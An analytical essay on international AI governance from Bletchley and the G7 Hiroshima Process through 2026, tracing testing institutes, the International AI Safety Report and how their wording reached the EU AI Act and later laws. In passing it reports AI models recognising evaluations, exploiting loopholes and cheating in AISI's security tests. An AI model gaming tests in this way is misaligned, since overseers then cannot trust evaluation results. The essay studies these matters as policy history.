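At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. Its founding members were the same ten states and the European Union that had agreed to the testing statement on the second day at Bletchley, and the network turned that small group into a lasting organisation. Kenya later agreed to join, while China stayed outside.

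The members mostly work on methods. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation. The work is slow, but it addresses Clegg's complaint, because a company has less reason to object to several institutes if they all accept the same test.

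The word "safety" has disappeared from the names of the institutes and their network. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and the network dropped the word in December. In October 2026 the United States renamed its center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", although TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the legal definition stayed the same for now.

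The American and British institutes changed their work less than their names. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported in 2025 that the American body would keep evaluating models and making voluntary agreements with companies. In July 2026 the American body tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with AISI. Observers took Britain's new name as a sign that AISI would stop working on bias, even though the government had promised in 2023 that the institute would examine social harms. AISI has since focused mainly on security, dangerous science and loss of control, but it has also studied whether chatbots mislead voters and flatter their users.

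Participation remains voluntary. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) noted that no rule obliged developers to share their models for evaluation. AISI has announced partnerships or continuing collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. As of late October 2026, it had announced none with Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI or xAI, all of which joined the testing statement. Some of these companies may have given access without announcing it, or dealt only with the American institute.

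Chinese developers are outside the arrangement, but AISI can test many of their models because they publish the weights. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the security abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. Early access to the best closed models therefore also gives governments some months to prepare for abilities that anyone will soon be able to download.

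### Bengio's mandate

Testing informs a government about one model at a time, and most governments have no team that can do the testing. The scientific report was meant for everyone at Bletchley. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists 29 countries and the European Union as having agreed to support the scientific report, including Mexico, which was not among the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

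Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work, and limited its scope. Bengio and his colleagues would summarise existing research on the abilities and risks of frontier AI and identify what still needed study. They would do no new research and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. They had to publish before the next summit, six months later.

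Academics with different specialities write the text under Bengio's direction. A panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. AISI, which belongs to one government and produces some of the evidence itself, coordinates the project and runs the secretariat.

Sunak said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the idea. Government delegates to the IPCC approve the summary of each major report line by line, which takes years of preparation but makes it hard for any of them to reject the findings later. No government approves the wording of Bengio's report, so his team can publish every year and include uncomfortable findings without negotiating over them. But a government that nominated a panel member has accepted much less than one that approved a climate summary, so phrases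 such as "backed by 30 countries" overstate what those countries agreed to.

Speed was probably the right choice because tests in this field can go out of date within months. The IPCC's procedure would have produced its first findings about GPT-4 long after most people had stopped using the model.

### Three editions

The interim report appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Seventy-five experts contributed to it, including panel members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. They covered only general-purpose AI, which excluded the narrow biological models that Britain had wanted the 2023 summit to cover. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as effects on jobs, privacy and market concentration. This range of risks was wider than Britain's plan for the 2023 summit and closer to the concerns of its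 critics.

The report's main finding was that developers understood little about how their own models worked, and that no existing method could give strong assurance that a model was safe. The experts disagreed about whether progress would slow or be very rapid, partly because they differed on whether more data and computation would be enough to overcome the models' weaknesses. They also disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI.

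The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the summit in Paris. About 100 experts took part, and the OECD joined the panel. Bengio added a note on OpenAI's o3 because the model's strong results in programming and reasoning came out after the writers had finished.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for firm evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared. The report mentions, without endorsing, two existing ways to ease the dilemma: safeguards that take effect when a warning sign appears, and rules that require developers to show evidence of safety before release. Its writers agreed that the models of the time could not cause a loss of human control over AI, but they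 disagreed about the future. Some thought such a loss implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

In the 2026 edition, published on 3 February, more than 100 experts focused on risks from AI's most advanced abilities. They found that AI had improved greatly at mathematics, programming and working independently, but failed at some simple tasks. Several developers had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

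The edition also warns that testing models before release, the summit's other project, could miss dangerous abilities, because models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Later that year, AISI reported cheating in all of its own evaluations of security abilities, and it could not rule out that Astra had recognised the simulation.

China had a member on the panel for all three editions of the report. The United States, which has the most leading AI developers, nominated a member for the first two but declined to back the third, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. American researchers still helped to write the third edition.

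### Whether any decision can be traced to the report

Bengio could not make recommendations, so governments had no advice from him to follow or ignore. Tracing a decision to the report would require showing that a government cited it as a reason for acting and probably would not have acted without it. Cases that meet both conditions are hard to find.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came too soon for the interim report to have shaped them much. Sixteen companies announced them four days after the report was published, so they must have negotiated most of the text beforehand. There is stronger evidence that the report influenced California. The experts who advised the state's governor on frontier AI in 2025 used its three categories of risk, and legislators drew on their advice for SB 53. But the report was one of many sources, and the legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024,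 which the governor vetoed.

Bengio also helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Any resemblance between the code and the report could therefore come from Bengio, who held strong views on AI risk before Britain appointed him to chair the report.

The Paris summit is evidence that the report did not have a large influence. The summit opened twelve days after the report's first full edition came out. The United States and Britain, which both had members on the panel, refused to sign the final statement. Although they had the same summary of the science, Britain wanted the statement to say more about national security and global governance, while the American vice president, JD Vance, wanted governments to put growth before safety.

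## Whether the forums set the agenda for later rules

By the end of 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Japan had all passed laws on advanced AI. The two forums of 2023 came before all four laws, but the timing alone does not show that the forums deserve credit for them. The claim that the forums "shaped" later rules can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

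*Agenda-setting* means deciding which questions others will later take up. To show it, one would look for a government that had ignored a question, took it up after one of the forums, and cited the forum as a reason. Borrowed wording is easier to trace. A later text must share an unusual phrase with the Code or the Bletchley Declaration, and the phrase must not come from an older document that both sets of drafters had read. A change in what governments or companies do is hardest to show because it requires some idea of what they would have done if neither forum had met.

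### From the White House to the Code

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight promises at the White House, each of which has a counterpart in the Code. They cover testing (action 1), rewards for outsiders who report flaws (action 2), public reports on models (action 3), information sharing (action 4), security for unreleased weights (action 6), watermarks (action 7), research on societal risks (action 8) and using AI to address major problems (action 9). The G7 added the actions on governance policies, technical standards and training data.

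Much of the wording matches too. On cyberattacks, the companies promised to test whether a model helps people find and exploit weaknesses, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 kept that qualification in the Code, and two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. The White House had consulted 20 governments about the promises, including every other member of the G7, and said it wanted the promises to support both the Hiroshima Process and the British summit.

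Some of the content is older than the White House list. The list includes models that copy themselves, and OpenAI had let outside testers look for that ability in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The concern went from that test into the companies' promises to the White House, and then into the Code, which seven governments and the EU endorsed. A legislator who copied this item from the Code would be borrowing indirectly from the companies the law was meant to regulate.

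### Where the wording went next

The clearest borrowing is in the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers agreed on in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified. The list opens with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. The remaining items follow those in the Code's first action one by one, in nearly the same words.

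| Risk | White House promises, July 2023 | The Code, October 2023 | AI Act, recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier access to weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | Adds nuclear | As in the Code |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, with the aside on defence | Yes, with the aside on defence | Yes, without the aside |
| Use of tools and control of physical systems | Yes | Adds critical infrastructure | As in the Code |
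| Models that copy themselves | Yes | Adds models that train other models | As in the Code |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation and threats to democratic values | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chain reaction of damage | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are the best evidence, because the White House list had neither item and so can't be the common source. The G7's odd phrase about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" reappears unchanged in the recital. But the European Commission helped negotiate the Code while it was also working on the Act, so it may itself have put the phrase into the Code. Even so, EU lawmakers attributed the list to international work, and legislators rarely acknowledge a source so openly.

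A recital imposes no duties, though. The duties on developers are in the Act's articles, which have other origins. The European Parliament had voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023, four months before the Code. The Hiroshima Process also gave opponents of those rules an argument. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, which could follow the G7's principles. The proposal failed, but a voluntary code can evidently help opponents of legislation as well as its supporters.

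The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments. A developer of one of the most capable models writes a safety framework, decides in advance which risks it will not accept, and proceeds only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Three of these are close to Bletchley's priorities. The four do not include bias or privacy, which the G7 had also listed.

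A common source can explain most of what looks like Bletchley's influence on the EU chapter. Anthropic published its first safety policy with thresholds in September 2023, before either forum had produced its main text, and other companies' policies followed the same pattern. Bengio also helped to lead the drafting of the chapter. The EU's drafters could have written the same chapter without reading the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul text.

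California's SB 53 is a similar case. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. None of the G7's or Bletchley's distinctive phrases appear in the law. It does use the word "frontier", which Britain made famous, but that is not evidence of the summit's influence, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had also published an outline of a law on powerful models that September, seven weeks before Bletchley.

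The Seoul commitments may still have helped SB 53 indirectly. By the time California's legislature voted in 2025, most leading developers had published a safety policy, several of them around the deadline set at Seoul, which made a law requiring such policies easier to pass. I infer this from the dates and know of no legislator's statement confirming it.

SB 53 also fixes a weakness of the G7 Code, which set no deadline for transparency reports, by requiring developers to publish theirs no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53, so its similarity to the forums' texts is not independent evidence that they set the agenda.

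Japan's AI law of May 2025 is the most directly linked to the Hiroshima Process, but it has the least force. It requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, and the government has treated the Hiroshima Process as one of those norms. But the law contains no penalties for developers. Japan chose not to turn the Code into binding rules, although it had more reason to do so than any other country because it started the Process.

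### The eight proposals that Bletchley put off

The UK Government reported that participants discussed eight "more ambitious policies" on the second day at Bletchley and agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France. The list is a fair test of agenda-setting because the host wrote down in advance what later meetings were supposed to take up.

| Proposal of November 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
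|---|---|
| Put voluntary commitments on a legal footing; agree common, measurable standards | Partly done: binding rules in the EU and California, with New York's due in January 2027, but no common standards |
| Presume some models dangerous until proven safe | Not in any of the four laws |
| Government testing early in training | Not required; state institutes mostly test shortly before release, by agreement |
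| Official limits on how often a model may fail or surprise | Not in any of the four laws |
| Safety testing in deployment, with an off-switch for critical infrastructure | Partly in the EU's Act, though the EU has postponed those duties |
| Settle how to treat open-source models | Still disputed; the G7 has agreed on terms |
| Protect elections from AI-made interference | A voluntary accord among companies in 2024; work on detection continues |
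| Share the benefits widely and protect everyone from harm | Many programmes, no binding duty |

The proposal for a legal footing got furthest, but legislators were already working on it, so its inclusion in the list may have been more a prediction of that progress than a cause of it.

The presumption of danger would have created what the summary calls "gates" that a model must pass before deployment. The legislatures of California, in 2024, and New York, in 2025, came nearest to this. Each passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though neither bill put the whole burden of proof on the developer. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York dropped the ban before its bill became final.

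The idea returned in the autumn of 2026. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters on 22 September that he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The week before, Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested basing it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations but cannot compel governments or banks to follow them. A technology board with the same powers could examine a model and publish a warning, but a national authority would have to block the release.

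Testing during training has become more common, but companies do it themselves, whereas participants at Bletchley wanted governments involved. Under the EU's code of practice, developers run lighter tests at set points during a model's development. Participants at Bletchley also discussed tools to forecast a model's abilities before training.

The EU's Act includes a form of off-switch, requiring that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as a safety component in critical infrastructure, be able to stop it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers also promised in November 2026 to plan ways of interrupting their models. Both measures are weaker than the "infallible" switch that participants discussed. To adopt the proposal on failure rates, a government would first need an agreed way to count failures.

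The debate over open-source models has produced terms for different degrees of openness. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 (2026) digital ministers endorsed a document setting out these distinctions, which they had prepared with help from the Open Source Initiative. They called openness a cornerstone of innovation and said little about its risks. Clear terms are useful because companies call very different things "open", but they do not settle whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that is good at breaking into networks.

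In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord in Munich to detect and label deceptive AI content in elections. By 2026 the G7 ministers were still discussing how to detect AI-made content, but mainly as protection against deceit and fraud, and their declaration does not mention elections. France contributed an open-source tool that combines several detectors so that users can compare the results.

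Two of the eight proposals have partly become law, but the hardest ones have not. If the forums set an agenda here, later governments chose which parts to adopt.

### From Seoul to Geneva

The Seoul summit of May 2024 followed Bletchley's plan most closely. Besides the company commitments, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to bring proposals to the next summit. Those thresholds could have given the second deferred proposal the measurable test it lacked, but the host of the next summit had other priorities.

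France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and focused it on investment, public benefit and sustainability. The summit produced no shared thresholds. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, and the European Commission planned to mobilise €200 billion, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, a Czech news report. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed the final statement. Britain and the United States did not, though Britain had prided itself on bringing the United States and China together behind one text at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

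The American position had changed with the presidency. Vice President Vance argued in Paris that AI would not bring an industrial revolution if governments stopped developers from taking risks. The Bletchley Declaration was too general to prevent a new administration from taking that view.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026 and stressed development and access to AI. This emphasis suited the last of the eight deferred proposals much better than the first three. Switzerland plans to host the following summit in Geneva in 2027.

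The Bletchley summit began a regular series of meetings where governments discuss AI. Britain could not be sure in 2023 that the series would continue, but it has, and more countries have taken part over time. Each host has chosen its own subject, so Bletchley could not set the agenda for later summits.

### The G7 from 2024 to 2026

The G7's work under Italy's presidency stayed fairly close to its work under Japan's. When the digital ministers met at Cernobbio on 15 October 2024, the outcomes of the Hiroshima Process were one of their four subjects, alongside AI in the public sector, digital government and digital identity (G7, 2024).

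The G7's emphasis changed under Canada's presidency in 2025. At the Kananaskis summit that June, the leaders adopted a statement on "AI for Prosperity" with 47 commitments, more than a third of the summit's total. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks G7 promises, counted only eight that recognised any risk and concluded that the leaders had deliberately turned from AI's risks to its rewards. Figures in the group's *G7 France* imply about 28 AI commitments in 2024, so the G7 was paying more attention to AI even as it became less concerned about the risks. The digital ministers kept the same emphasis when they met in Montréal in December. The UK Government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) covers AI for growth, quantum technologies, a competitive digital economy and secure supply chains, and includes a plan to help small firms adopt AI.

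The ministers' declaration of May 2026 was still cautious. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) describes it as a minimal agreement, and AI's energy use as the main dispute with the United States. The ministers recognised that malicious users could turn AI to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but promised a "pro-innovation approach" to such risks. The Hiroshima texts of 2023 had called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The 2026 declaration changed this to "secure, responsible and trustworthy", dropping "safe" after the testing institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

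The ministers gave the Hiroshima Process some new work. They praised the revised Reporting Framework as a way to make companies' risk assessments more consistent, and planned talks with the OECD and the network of testing institutes on how to compare risk frameworks.

Shortly before the G7 leaders met at Evian on 15 June, President Trump told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its advanced models, on grounds of national security. According to Boursorama's *Les dirigeants du G7 s'engagent à renforcer leur coopération en matière d'IA*, the leaders then discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", countries or companies, could use American models to build better cyber defences. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google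 joined them for a working lunch. The urgent question for the European leaders was whether they could use the best models at all, which was not raised at either forum in 2023.

On 20 October 2026 the digital ministers met again online, and the French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI. 春夏冬, using the Japanese ministry's provisional translation, reports that the ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before a model reaches the market, and that the chair recorded a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that the ministers also agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk.

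The statement also lists a dedicated high-level group as an option. The G7 currently handles the subject in four separate groups: the digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a group under the foreign ministries. A high-level group could bring them together quickly if a serious problem involved all four. The ministers did not decide to create one, and the shorter Jiji report does not mention it. Because this was a chair's statement, the option may have had the support of only a few members.

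The G7's October statement resembled Britain's 2023 approach in two ways. It used the British term "frontier AI models" instead of "advanced AI systems", the G7's term in 2023. It also divided the risks into misuse by malicious people and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, as the Bletchley Declaration had done. "Frontier AI" had become common among companies and legislators by then, so the G7 may not have taken the term from Britain. Still, G7 ministers now had a separate agenda item for the risks that Britain had put first in 2023 and the G7 had grouped with bias and privacy.

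France pushed further on 9 November with the Paris Call. The heads of six states or governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed it, along with ten companies and four people from civil society, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.

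Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list that day. Only two of the seven G7 countries had signed. The British and Japanese prime ministers attended the meeting but were not among the signatories, and the Japanese prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Libnanews notes that France's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The commitment had the same legal standing as the Code did in October 2023, although it now had signatories.

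The signatories credited the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork, along with Evian, a United Nations Security Council meeting in September and a separate call for control of frontier models. They did not list Bletchley. The sentence about frontier models crossing borders in their "development, deployment and impact" closely matches the French chair's October statement.

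### The case that the forums mattered

The AI Act's explicit borrowing supports the view that the forums set the agenda for later rules, but the stronger argument rests on what was already available to governments when they became alarmed in 2026. In October the G7 ministers wanted information about risks, comparable tests and agreed standards. The chair's statement names the network of testing institutes, the OECD's working group on AI governance, the Reporting Framework and the international standards bodies as places to do that work. The Reporting Framework comes from the Hiroshima Process, and the network grew out of the group that backed government testing at Bletchley. The ministers took the Hiroshima Process and their own May declaration as the basis for further cooperation.

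Building a new organisation takes years, and without the forums, ministers might have spent the autumn of 2026 arguing over who should chair one. 春夏冬 makes the related point that Japan keeps its influence as long as the G7 builds on a process Japan started, but would have had to compete for influence in a new institution.

This argument would hold even if nobody had followed the Code. It shows that the forums affected where governments turned for help, though this is a smaller effect than changing what developers are allowed to do. But the cooperation with developers envisaged in the October statement is voluntary, so the critics' worry that voluntary promises delay legislation applies here too.

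### The case for politics, companies and events

The rival explanation is that the forums reflected a concern that ChatGPT had raised in many countries at once. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento were working on AI rules before the Code or the Declaration existed, and companies had written the first promises. On this view, two governments that react to the same product will produce similar rules even if neither reads the other's documents.

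National politics also explains the changes of direction better than the forums do. The United States helped write the Code in 2023. Under a new administration in 2025, and with the Code unchanged, it refused the Paris statement and supported an AI statement devoted to prosperity at Kananaskis. Jiji Press' *AI開発規制を抑制=G20イノベーション相会議* reports that G20 innovation ministers met in North Carolina on 2 September 2026 and agreed that new rules should only fill gaps left by existing ones. All seven G7 countries belong to the G20, and they might have insisted on more if the G7 had really adopted a frontier safety agenda.

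The mood changed within weeks. The Canadian Press linked Solomon's talks on 22 September to warnings that had caused global alarm, and Jiji Press linked the October meeting to AI's suspected role in a sharp rise in hacking of Japanese companies' computers. Anthropic's Mythos had already worried security experts in the spring, and AISI's tests had led to unsanctioned attacks on real organisations over the summer. No summit took place in those weeks that could explain the change.

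These explanations are largely compatible because they explain different things. The incidents and the models' new abilities account well for when governments acted, but less well for the form of the response, since alarm about hacking could as easily have led to a treaty, a licensing system or a ban. Ministers chose common evaluations, incident reports and voluntary publication, much of which was already in the texts of 2023 and 2024. But companies had also proposed these measures for themselves, and they required the least of governments, so habit and convenience may explain the choice just as well as the forums do.

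The evidence that the forums changed companies' conduct is the weakest. The best example is the rise in published safety policies around the Seoul deadline, but this shows a change in documents. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how a government acts when it is determined to change who may use a model. It issued the order on national security grounds, without reference to the Code or any summit.

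Three meetings planned for 2027 will make it easier to tell which explanation is right than the record so far does. The United States takes over the G7 presidency, Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and Switzerland hosts the summit in Geneva. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, intends to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, according to Libnanews. If the American presidency continues the October work on frontier AI, and even creates the high-level group, the subject will this time have outlasted a change of host. If it returns to prosperity alone, the explanation based on national politics will look stronger.
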